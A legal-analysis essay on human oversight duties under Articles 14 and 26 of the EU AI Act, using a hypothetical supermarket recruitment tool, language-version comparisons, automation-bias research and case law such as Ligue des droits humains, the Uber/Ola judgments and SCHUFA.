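It is unclear whether a provider has to offer all of these. In *Human oversight of AI systems*, an In Principle article, Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, argues that a separate duty to make every output reversible would ban many systems, including some medical devices, because nobody can undo their effects. He therefore accepts either a reversible output or a chance to decide against using the system before anything irreversible happens. That seems sensible, but in ordinary speech a person who is "able to do A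 or B" can usually choose between them, so an applicant could argue that both options must be open.

Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Intervening can be as simple as correcting a setting while the system runs. Recital 73 adds that, where appropriate, the system should respond to its human operator and have built-in constraints that it cannot override.

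The designs below would probably fall on either side of the line for the recruitment tool.

| Provision | Would probably meet it | Would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) and (2): oversee, to prevent or minimise risks | The recruiter sees rankings, reasons and rejection rates by age and sex before any message goes out | The tool sends rejections itself and gives her a monthly count of applications processed |
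| (a): understand and duly monitor | The tool warns her when applications arrive in a format that the firm never tested, and she can report the fault | A green light shows that the software is running |
| (b): remain aware of over-reliance | She records her own view of some files before she sees the score | A warning appears once, at installation |
| (c): correctly interpret | The score comes with its scale and the main factors behind it | The screen shows "80" and nothing else |
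| (d): disregard, override or reverse | She can move a candidate up, and the change carries through to the final list | Head office must approve each change, and does so after the rejections have gone out |
| (e): intervene or stop | A pause button holds all messages and keeps every application | Only the firm's helpdesk can stop the tool, on the next working day |

Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden, groups the requirements differently in a chapter on Article 14 published in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, Fink uses three markers of effective oversight: the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system, and working environment. Points (a) and (c) are largely about comprehension, and points (d) and (e) about authority. Environment is harder to find in the list, though point (b) touches on it, as do the interface requirement in Article 14(1)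 and the deployer's duty of support in Article 26(2).

Treating environment as a separate marker is useful because a recruiter whose tool has every feature in the middle column may still have only one afternoon to review four hundred files. In a podcast on the same research, Fink says civil servants are set up for failure when they are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the time or understanding to influence them.

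### Monitoring and suspending under Article 26(5)

Article 26(5) requires the supermarket chain itself to monitor the tool and, where relevant, to pass information back to the software firm.

The chain has further duties if it has reason to consider that the tool, used according to its instructions, may present a risk under Article 79(1). Such a risk is, roughly, more danger to health, safety or fundamental rights than is acceptable for that kind of product. The chain must then suspend use of the tool and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

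"Reason to consider" and "may" set a low threshold, and suspension applies to the whole system, not to one output. If the chain notices that the tool puts nearly every applicant over fifty in the bottom half, it probably has to stop using the tool while someone investigates, and correcting the affected files would not be enough.

Read literally, the duty to suspend use covers only risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions. If a chain's recruiter ignored the instructions, the chain would breach Article 26(1), but on that reading the duty to suspend would not apply. A court that interprets the Act in light of its purpose would be unlikely to accept this as a reason for the chain to keep using the system.

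A financial institution meets the monitoring duty if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The German text published by the Council of the EU limits this exception to the duty to monitor ("Überwachungspflicht"), so a bank would still have to suspend a dangerous credit-scoring system.

Wojdyło's In Principle article concludes that deployers must have the system overseen, although Article 26 never says so directly. He treats this omission as an essential defect. Read literally, Article 26(2) only settles who should oversee the system if anyone does, and Article 26(3) protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. He infers the duty from other provisions. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to set out the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow those instructions. Article 27 also requires certain deployers,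 mainly public bodies, to describe how they implement oversight, which implies that they must implement it.

A court would very probably agree, since otherwise a deployer could lawfully leave every feature in the table unused. The argument is weakest if the provider's instructions leave out oversight altogether. It then rests on Article 26(2) and the purpose of the Act.

### Does oversight mean control?

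The English text of the Act gives little support to an applicant who argues that the recruiter must direct the tool, beyond watching it and stepping in. People often describe Article 14 as requiring human control, but in the English text on artificialintelligenceact.eu the article uses the word "control" only once, in the phrase "border control". Article 26 uses it for the deployer's power over input data and logs. Recital 27 mentions systems that humans can appropriately control and oversee, but it is summarising ethics guidelines from 2019, and a recital cannot add a duty.

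In the French text published by the Council of the EU, Article 14 is headed "Contrôle humain", and its first paragraph requires "un contrôle effectif". English readers can easily misread "contrôle" as "control". It can mean power over something, but it often means a check, as when an inspector checks tickets on a train.

The French text of the Act uses "contrôle" to mean both checking and command. Article 17 refers to the "contrôle" of a system's design and quality, and Article 43 lets assessment bodies "contrôler" whether a system complies, both in the sense of checking. Articles 16 and 19 cover logs that are "sous leur contrôle", meaning in the provider's power. In Article 14 the checking sense seems to fit better, because the powers to override and stop are listed separately. French counsel could reply that the list just spells out what command consists of.

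The other language versions give that reply little support. The German text uses "menschliche Aufsicht", which is close to supervision, and the Council of the EU's Italian text uses "sorveglianza umana", which is close to watching over. In Article 26, both texts use their words for control, "Kontrolle" and "controllo", to describe power over input data and logs.

The Spanish text in the BOE, Spain's official gazette, calls the requirement "supervisión humana" but uses the verb "vigilar" (to watch) for both "oversee" in the first paragraph and "monitor" in point (a). The original Spanish edition of the guide from AESIA, the regulator, uses "vigilancia humana" for the whole article, so AESIA does not seem to think the choice of noun matters much.

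Given this comparison, a court is unlikely to require the overseer to direct the system at every moment. But a company could not rely on the comparison to argue that watching is enough, because the overseer has powers to override and stop the system regardless of which noun the heading uses.

The language versions of point (d) also differ in smaller ways. The overseer can act "in any particular situation" in the English version and "en cualquier situación concreta" in the Spanish, but the French omits "any" and says "dans une situation particulière". For "override", the French version uses "remplacer" (replace) and the Spanish uses "invalidar" (invalidate). A tool that let the recruiter cancel a ranking but not enter her own would fit the Spanish better than the French, so a court would have to rely on the article's purpose to decide which reading applies.

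### Must someone look at each decision?

None of these language versions specifies how often the overseer must use the listed abilities. The supermarket chain could hold every rejection until the recruiter approves it, or let rejections go out automatically while she watches a dashboard, able to hold any of them back or stop the tool.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person to a gate if she is part of the decision process and nothing comes out without her, and to a switch if the process runs by itself and she can correct it from outside. They place human oversight on the switch side. They define an overseer as someone who is prepared for the task and in a position to monitor the system and intervene, but who does not have to take part in every decision.

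The same recruiter can have both roles, but she then oversees a process she is part of and may lose her critical distance. If nobody else can oversee it in real time, Baum and Laux suggest that an independent person should review the overall pattern of decisions.

The paper proposes a vocabulary for several disciplines and does not set out to interpret the Act's terms, so a deployer would have to find the same idea in the Act itself, which contains much of it. Recital 73 describes an overseer who decides whether, when and how to intervene, a description that fits poorly with someone whose approval is always needed. Article 14(5) separately requires people to confirm biometric matches.

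The drafting history also helps the deployer. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) describes the forms of oversight that the Commission listed in its 2020 White Paper on AI. These include human validation of each output before it takes effect, later review of decisions, live monitoring with the power to intervene, and operating limits built in at the design stage. So the Commission saw prior approval as one option among several at least four years before the Act became law.

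The contrary argument starts from point (d), which requires that the overseer be able to reject an output "in any particular situation". She can hardly reject one she knows nothing about. Point (a) already covers monitoring the system's operation, so point (d) ought to add something. Recital 7 also refers to the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles. Griesel and Matschak report that the declaration envisages human monitoring of all outcomes that affect people's safety and fundamental rights. The declaration is not binding and calls for proportionate measures, so it could only support an argument that already had a basis in Article 14.

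Wojdyło, in In Principle, reads point (d) as requiring oversight that depends on whether anyone can undo the result. His example is software that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those who appear to be cheating. A removed student loses the chance to sit the exam, so a person must see each proposed removal in time to stop it. If people can undo the results, he would allow review afterward, even if it covers only results that someone challenges, and he recommends periodic tests of other results as good practice. He thinks point (e) may require less, because an overseer can correct or halt a faulty system without following individual cases.

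The Spanish regulator, AESIA, is stricter. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. It does not particularly recommend relying on later correction, because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse. In its examples, a doctor approves each insulin dose and a public official decides how much aid each family receives.

The guide places these two levels under a general principle that humans keep ultimate command. A person who watches live and can stop an output before it takes effect fits neither level well, although Baum and Laux mainly have that arrangement in mind. The guide also leaves the choice of level to the deployer. The guide is better evidence of what a cautious Spanish company should do than of what Article 14 means.

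The phrase "in any particular situation" describes when the power must be available, but not how often anyone must consider using it. The power is of little use, though, if the overseer cannot tell that something is wrong. The Court of Justice will therefore probably not require a person to look at every decision made with a high-risk system. It is more likely to require that the overseer can find and stop any individual output while stopping it still makes a difference. If outputs have serious effects that nobody can undo, the overseer would have to look at each one.

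A job rejection falls somewhere in between, because the chain can undo it until it has hired someone else. A tool that held rejections for a few days, showed the reasons and flagged doubtful cases would have a good chance of meeting point (d), even if the recruiter opened only some of the files. A tool that filled the vacancies overnight would not have a good chance, because the recruiter would see the rejections too late to undo them.

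There is also a practical reason not to require a check of every file. Leiden University reports Fink's view that people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but are better at giving affected people a hearing. A recruiter who had to look at all four hundred applications might only glance at each one, which would give applicants little protection.

### AI agents that work faster than people

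Suppose the chain replaces its ranking tool with an AI agent that searches for candidates, writes to them, books interviews and sends rejections, taking hundreds of actions an hour. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the usual forms of oversight do not work well for such systems. There is little point in having an agent if a person must approve each action, but a person who reviews only overall patterns may discover a harm only after it has happened.

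Under one proposal, a person would set an AI agent's rules and limits before it starts, then inspect its logs and revise the rules. The person would also set conditions, such as a high level of uncertainty, that trigger a handover to a human.

Baum and colleagues consider advance rules arguably in line with Article 14, and recital 73 supports this view because it calls for constraints that the system cannot override. But Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use, and rules written in advance do not by themselves let anyone do that. The handovers and a working stop function would have to meet most of the legal requirement. Baum and colleagues do present advance rules as a complement to intervention.

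Point (d) is harder to satisfy. If the agent has rejected three hundred people and filled the jobs before the recruiter looks, she never had a real chance to decide otherwise in any of their cases. One solution is to let the agent search and sort at full speed but hold each rejection until a person has had a realistic chance to stop it. Other software could pick out the cases that most need her attention. The In Principle article accepts such help as long as the overseer herself remains aware of what the system is doing. Wojdyło also expects some systems to become slower, and would rather change their architecture than relax the law.

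Some AI systems have to act before a person could intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, where people can only adjust the settings in advance. Separate EU vehicle rules largely govern cars, but the same problem could arise under Article 14 with an AI safety component in an electricity grid that has to disconnect a line within a fraction of a second. Waiting for a person's approval would allow the damage that the component is meant to prevent.

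A court would probably rely on "as appropriate and proportionate" to excuse the provider from offering a veto over each disconnection. It could still ask whether the operator was able to switch to another form of protection beforehand, for example before a storm of a kind the system was known to handle badly. The provider of a recruitment agent could hardly use the same excuse, because sending a rejection email two days later does very little harm.

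## Must the oversight work, or is a reasonable effort enough?

Suppose the software firm supplies its ranking tool with clear explanations, a working pause button and a warning about automation bias. The supermarket chain trains its recruiter and gives her enough time. The tool still marks women down, she does not notice, and forty women are wrongly rejected. Whether anyone has breached the AI Act depends partly on what kind of duty Article 14 imposes.

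A person under an obligation of result breaches it if they don't achieve the required outcome, however hard they tried. An obligation of effort requires only suitable measures, whether or not they achieve the outcome. In French contract law, for example, a carrier has to deliver the parcel, while a doctor normally has to treat the patient with care but does not promise a cure.

EU law contains both duties to achieve a result and duties to make a reasonable effort. In Commission v Bulgaria (C-488/15, 2017), the Court of Justice held that Bulgaria had broken EU air quality law simply because its particle pollution exceeded the limits. Duties to take "appropriate" measures usually require only a reasonable effort, like a doctor's duty to a patient.

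The AI Act uses neither label, and it does not settle which outcome would count. A court could require that the tool cause no unlawful harm, or only that the recruiter really be able to spot such harm and stop it. A software firm can test whether recruiters can catch errors, but it can hardly promise that they will catch every one.

### The argument that oversight has to work

Article 14(1) uses the words "shall" and "effectively". "Shall" makes the duty binding but does not show whether it requires a result or only an effort, because EU laws use the word for both. "Effectively" is more useful to the rejected applicants because in ordinary speech it refers to results, so a smoke alarm that never goes off is not effective even if the manufacturer did its best.

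The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that because the Act requires effective oversight, effectiveness is the standard for legal assessment. A provider could respond that it only has to "enable" awareness of automation bias and is not responsible for whether the overseer is actually aware of it. They reject this because the requirement would mean nothing if a provider never checked whether its measures worked.

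*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), goes further by defining effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. By that definition, the recruiter who missed the pattern did not provide effective oversight. But the EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation, so an applicant could use the paper's reasoning but not cite it as an authority on Article 14.

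The purpose of Article 14 also helps the applicants. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, point out that EU policy papers often linked human oversight to human autonomy, but that the Act does not state autonomy as an aim. A recruiter who decides freely but badly has still exercised her autonomy. But if the aim is to reduce risk, as in Article 14(2), her involvement is valuable only to the extent that it reduces risk.

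Corrêa and colleagues also conclude that the Act only partly puts its aims into practice. Among other gaps, they find too little in it about how an organisation should arrange oversight and nothing about how long oversight should last. An applicant would ask the court to fill such gaps in light of the Act's purpose. The chain's lawyers would answer that a legislature wanting to guarantee an outcome would not have left these gaps.

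The weak point in the applicants' argument is the position of the word "effectively". Article 14(1) requires a design that lets people effectively oversee the system, but it does not require the system's outputs to be free of discrimination. Other laws prohibit discrimination, and the women could rely on those whatever Article 14 means.

### The argument for reasonable effort

The provider's lawyers would start with Article 14(2), under which human oversight "shall aim to" prevent or minimise risks. Oversight can aim to prevent a risk and fail, and minimising a risk leaves some of it in place. The same paragraph mentions risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Article 9, on risk management, allows some risk to remain if it is judged acceptable. It would be odd if Article 14 then made the provider responsible for every harm that oversight failed to prevent.

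They would also rely on "commensurate" in paragraph 3 and "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" in paragraph 4. Such wording usually leaves a company some choice in how to comply. An obligation of result tends to specify a fixed outcome, such as a pollution limit, but Article 14 sets no maximum number of missed errors.

These are good arguments against requiring a guarantee of harmless outcomes, but they are less convincing as arguments that trying is enough. "Proportionate" can reduce what the recruiter must be able to do, for example by excusing the firm from explaining every calculation. That does not necessarily mean the firm complies if she cannot do even what remains. If the pause button fails when she presses it, the firm has not given her a way to pause the system, however much it spent on the button.

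The deployer's duty in Article 26(2) divides in a similar way. The chain must choose people who "have" the necessary competence, training and authority. If the recruiter took a two-day course and still does not know what a score means, the chain has made an effort but has not appointed a competent overseer. If she is competent and well supported but still misses something, Article 26(2) does not make the chain liable for her mistake.

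The text seems to fit a mixed duty best. The overseer must actually have the abilities, as far as the risks require, but nobody has to guarantee that she will use them successfully every time.

### The rewritten AI literacy duty as a test

The 2026 amendments can help test this reading, because they softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4 but did not change the wording of Article 14. The European Union also added a sentence to Article 4 saying that providers and deployers do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

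The same regulation contains another openly effort-based standard. A new ban covers AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. If a system is not meant for this but foreseeably can do it, the provider may sell it with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards can be adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

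An applicant would argue from these examples that the EU legislature knows how to write a duty of effort and how to say that it is not requiring a guarantee. When it revised the Act in 2026, it added no such wording to Article 14. A court could infer that the legislature meant "effectively" to require more than suitable measures.

This inference deserves little weight. The reasons given in the recital on Article 4 concern only literacy. Stakeholders had said that a strict duty did not suit every type of provider and deployer, and data suggested that it burdened smaller companies in particular. Article 4 also covers all AI systems, including a shop's chatbot, while Article 14 covers only high-risk ones. Lawmakers could easily have thought the literacy duty too broad without forming any view on how strict the oversight duty is.

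The original literacy duty in Article 4 was also worded as a duty of effort, since it required companies to take measures to ensure sufficient literacy "to their best extent". A company could therefore argue that the new sentence about guarantees only clarified the existing duty. If so, the lack of a similar sentence in Article 14 would not show that human oversight must succeed.

The wording of Article 14 is the same, but a new paragraph in Article 2 lets the Commission limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 for certain AI products, where other EU product law protects people at least as well. The overall level of protection must not fall. The recruitment tool is not one of these products, but the provision shows that lawmakers changed where the oversight duty applies without discussing what it demands.

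The amendment may matter more in a narrower dispute. A chain whose recruiter does not understand the tool might cite the new sentence to argue that the law no longer guarantees anyone's knowledge. That argument should fail, because the sentence begins with "This obligation", meaning the one in Article 4, and Article 26(2) still requires overseers to have the necessary competence.

### The closest judgment: a hacked tax agency

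In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had entered the computer system of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data online. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred sued. One of them, known as VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone would misuse her data or even blackmail or kidnap her. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), Case C-340/21.

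The GDPR requires organisations to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to keep personal data secure. The Bulgarian court asked whether a successful attack proves that the measures were not appropriate, and the judges in Luxembourg said no. The GDPR refers to a level of security "appropriate to the risk", and a recital refers to measures to "mitigate" risks, so the regulation sets up a system for managing risk rather than eliminating it. The judges also pointed out that the organisation must be able to show that its measures were suitable, which would make no sense if every breach automatically proved that they were not.

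A national court must still identify the risks and their severity, then decide whether the measures suited those risks, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. The organisation has some discretion, but good intentions are not enough, because the court must examine the substance of the measures, how the organisation applied them and their "practical effects" on security.

The Court of Justice of the European Union also placed the burden of proof on the agency. The first Bulgarian court had dismissed VB's claim partly because she had not proved that the agency failed to act. This was an error, because the GDPR requires the organisation to be able to demonstrate compliance. If victims had to prove what was wrong with a system they had never seen, their right to compensation would lose much of its effect. Advocate General Pitruzzella, who advised the judges, had described the agency's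 position as liability for presumed fault, according to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* (2023).

Much of this reasoning would apply to Article 14, where "commensurate with the risks" resembles "appropriate to the risk" and "minimise" is close to "mitigate". The Court would therefore probably not treat the forty wrongful rejections as proof that the oversight was inadequate. It would ask what the oversight measures were, whether they suited a tool that decides who gets work, and what they achieved in practice, so written procedures that nobody followed would not help the chain much.

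The GDPR's approach to the burden of proof is harder to apply to the AI Act, which has no similar general accountability clause. But the software firm, as provider, must draw up technical documentation showing that its high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14, so a court has a basis in the text for expecting the firm to justify its design. A court has less basis in the text for expecting the chain to justify how it met its Article 26 duties, although the GDPR's accountability rule will often apply because the chain is handling applicants' personal data.

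Another difference favours the applicants. Outside criminals attacked the Bulgarian agency, whereas the software firm built the tool that marked the women down and the chain chose to use it. A judge may be less willing to accept that some failures are unavoidable when the failure comes from the defendant's own product.

### Do people catch the errors?

If a court looks at practical effects, it will have to consider research on how people behave when they check an AI system's advice. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment similar to the supermarket's situation. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the numbers.

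The researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. To simulate a job, the applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. To simulate a loan, they received money from a lender and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI tools to predict who would do well. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality. A "generic" version took them into account and came to favour men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly.

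In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. Of these professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 saw the fair tool's grades and 477 saw the generic tool's. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

The professionals followed the generic tool, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. Those who used the fair tool did not, and the generic tool led its users to discriminate against women and Italians. So the human check did not remove the generic tool's bias, even though the researchers had told participants that relying on that tool might lead them to discriminate.

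This was not because people obeyed the software. Even when the tool graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants disagreed with the tool very often, but partly to follow their own preferences, and not in the cases where disagreement would have made the result fairer. Most would have earned more by following either tool.

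Interviews with 13 of the participants help explain this. They saw their role as representing their employer, expressed little willingness to challenge company guidelines, and wanted clearer advice on when to override. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), concludes that policies often assume human oversight will automatically counteract AI bias, and that its results overturn this assumption. The report does not necessarily represent the Commission's position, but a lawyer would point out that the Commission paid for it.

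Experts can also err in the opposite direction by relying too much on the system, which Article 14 calls automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience.

These results do not prove that human oversight cannot work. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were paid for picking good performers, not for preventing discrimination. They had no training as overseers, could not stop the tool and saw only 12 pairs, too few to reveal much of a pattern. In other settings, recruiters who looked through an AI system's suggestions and then searched by hand have produced lists that were fairer by gender than the system's own.

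The Joint Research Centre's tools were also simple by today's standards. They used random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, and considered at most six facts about each applicant. A modern language model can read the whole application and write a persuasive paragraph about it, which might make people more willing to follow a bad recommendation. If the model is usually right, its errors will also be rarer and probably harder to notice. But the paragraph could just as well give the recruiter better reasoning to check, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether people would oversee advanced systems better or worse.

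### Can a law require awareness of automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14(4)(b), on remaining aware of automation bias, is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They found little in the drafting history to explain why lawmakers singled out this bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier see several obstacles to enforcing the duty to raise awareness of automation bias. The first is that the software firm controls only some of the causes. Article 14 puts the duty on the firm, which designs the screen and writes the instructions, but tiredness, workload, training and the social setting also contribute to the bias, and these depend mainly on the recruiter and the supermarket chain. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore read Article 26(2) together with Article 14 and require deployers to raise awareness too, to the extent that they control the causes. A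 court could accept this fairly easily, because "necessary" training for an overseer should cover the one bias that the Act mentions.

Awareness is also hard to prove because it is a state of mind. Although courts often establish states of mind, such as a defendant's intent, a single decision will rarely be enough evidence here. The recruiter may have agreed with the ranking because she relied on it too much, or because it was right. Psychologists normally need many decisions and an experiment to tell the difference, and re-enacting the recruiter's work would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records.

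Even experts may not agree on a right answer against which to compare an overseer's decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring. Suppose the provider treats a tool as fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, so the ratio is 75% and the tool fails the provider's test. But interviewing one more woman would have reversed the result, and the employer may reasonably think the process was fair. EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's figure, and courts applying that law have relied less on statistics than on context.

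Their own proposal contains some tension. They suggest that automation bias, if it occurs, could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed to enable awareness effectively. After the Bulgarian judgment, a court would probably accept it as evidence but not as proof, because people can know about a bias and still fall for it, just as a well-protected computer system can still be hacked.

The narrow focus on automation bias may also do harm. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may design systems that encourage overseers to reject too many outputs, to avoid accusations of encouraging blind trust. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study already distrusted the tools, and when they overrode the fair one, they sometimes did so to favour people they preferred. A stronger warning about automation bias could have made those decisions less fair.

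Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. Judges would have a more definite test than "awareness", and a warning that researchers had found useless would no longer count as compliance. Small companies would find the duty harder to follow, because the research is unsettled and changes quickly.

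### Could a court call oversight effective if it rarely works?

Both sides can use the experiments. Applicants can cite them to show that failure was foreseeable. If a provider knows, or could easily find out, that professionals follow a discriminatory tool as readily as a fair one, it cannot plausibly claim that a recruiter's presence and a line in the manual will protect anyone. Article 14(2) covers risks from proper use as well as foreseeable misuse, so the provider has to plan for ordinary human behaviour.

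The provider can reply that the law does not require the impossible. Under Article 8 of the Act, compliance takes account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If nobody knows how to make recruiters reliably notice discrimination when they review files one at a time, a provider that uses the best available methods has arguably done what Article 14 requires.

This reply has limits, because the state of the art includes more than a person reviewing one file at a time. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its study, recommends moving from individual oversight to a wider system, with continuous monitoring of results and guidance on when to override. In the recruitment example, someone who sees rejection rates by sex each week is much more likely to notice the problem than a recruiter reviewing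 individual files. If such measures are affordable and the firm left them out, it will struggle to argue that it could not have provided effective oversight.

A court is unlikely to conclude from general studies that human oversight can never be effective, because that would leave Article 14 with no purpose, and the principle of effectiveness discourages such a reading. It is more likely to look at the particular arrangement and ask whether the firm tested the tool with people like the recruiter, under similar time pressure, and whether they noticed errors that the testers had planted. A firm with decent results could have complied even if it lost track of forty applicants, but one that never ran such a test would have little to show a judge who asked about practical effects.

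The hardest case is a firm that ran the test and found that people caught almost none of the tool's mistakes. If the firm improved the design and the results stayed poor, it could sell the tool under a pure effort reading, because it had made a real effort, but not under the mixed reading, because nobody could oversee the system effectively. The Court of Justice would probably choose the stricter reading for a system that can cause people to lose their livelihood or their health. The firm could still limit the tool to a use in which people can catch its mistakes, or wait until it finds a design that lets them.

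## Does a person who approves almost everything count as overseeing?

Suppose the recruiter decides on 400 of the tool's recommendations in a month and approves 396. She may have read every file and found that the tool was nearly always right. Or she may have rubber-stamped them, clicking "approve" without opening a file. The AI Act has no test for telling these two cases apart. The closest judgments concern airline passengers, taxi drivers, borrowers, jobseekers and patients, and most apply data protection law.

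### Airline passengers

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff must then review each match individually "by non-automated means". A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's version of these rules, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the challenge in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022).

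The judges upheld the directive only by reading strict limits into it, and the human check was one reason they found the system acceptable. Commission figures showed that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were false matches. An officer who approved almost all of these matches would have been wrong most of the time.

The judges therefore spelled out what an individual review involves. Each country must give its unit enough staff and equipment. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, explains that the staff must also have clear, precise and objective criteria for verifying a match. They must check whether the person may really be involved in serious crime and whether the software's results are discriminatory. They may not pass the match on if they find no reasonable ground for suspicion. They must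 keep records, and if the human and automated results conflict, the police should prefer the human one. A passenger must also learn enough about how the system works "to decide with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court.

The judges also restricted the software, holding that the phrase "pre-determined criteria" rules out machine learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement. One of their reasons was that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, human review of that match becomes pointless. A rejected job applicant could make the same argument about a ranking tool that gives the recruiter no reasons. But the AI Act has no phrase equivalent to "pre-determined criteria", and the judges were not setting a general rule about AI.

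The judgment has other limits as a guide to Article 14. The directive expressly requires a human check of every match, but Article 14 does so only for remote biometric identification. The case also concerned state surveillance of millions of travellers, almost all of them innocent, and the Court of Justice tests such schemes for strict necessity. Finally, the judges described a proper review but did not assess how any particular officer worked.

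### Taxi drivers and a "symbolic" check

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to assess what Uber's staff had actually done when the company closed the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud. The drivers asked for the information that the GDPR guarantees to people subject to solely automated decisions, including meaningful information about the logic involved. Uber replied that they had no right to this information because employees on its risk team had made the decisions.

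The district court had accepted Uber's explanation in March 2021. On the same day, it ordered Ola, a competing taxi app, to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. According to *The Ola Uber judgments* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

The appeal judgments followed on 4 April 2023. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in the EU agency's database on platform work, reports that the judges rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence because the reviews were only symbolic. Uber had not spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts or explained how well qualified its reviewers were.

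According to *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, three of the four drivers who sued Uber succeeded. The third plaintiff lost because it was not clear enough that Uber had wrongly refused his request. The firm concludes that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. So even if a company uses one procedure for everyone, its human check can count in some cases and fail in others.

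Accounts of these rulings conflict. One of the summaries titled *April 2023* (2023) from WageIndicator, a foundation that collects labour judgments, states that all the deactivations it covers involved meaningful human intervention. It describes a risk team that contacted drivers and decided after talking to them. The court gave more than one Uber judgment that day, which may explain part of the difference. If the summary is right about the drivers it covers, the contrast would suggest that talking to the person affected is good evidence of a real review.

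The Ola appeal concerned a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the way the app allocated rides (WageIndicator, *April 2023*, 2023). Across the Uber and Ola cases, the court treated several processes as automated decisions, including setting prices and assigning rides. A human reviewer could hardly have approved each decision, because the apps make them constantly and within seconds.

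The drivers won a right to information. The court decided only that Uber had not shown enough to take the decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It did not order Uber to reinstate anyone or to improve its reviews, and it did not set a standard for how a risk team should work.

### When a score is already the decision

Eight months later the Court of Justice made it harder for companies to rely on a human at the end of the process. A German woman, known as OQ, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms, withheld the details as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

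In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the judges divided Article 22(1) of the GDPR into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's defence concerned the first condition, and the judges rejected it because the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score.

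This changed the role of the bank's employee in the analysis. If the bank's refusal had been the decision, the judges would have had to ask how much the employee contributed to it. They treated the score as the decision instead, and because a computer produced the score, they needed only one paragraph on the word "solely". They dealt with the bank under the third condition, by asking how strongly it drew on the score. That condition was met because the German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in "almost all cases".

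The CJEU also relied on the purpose of Article 22. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had taken no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not have the information. The judges called this a gap in legal protection and a risk of circumvention. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company breaks it even if the person affected never objects.

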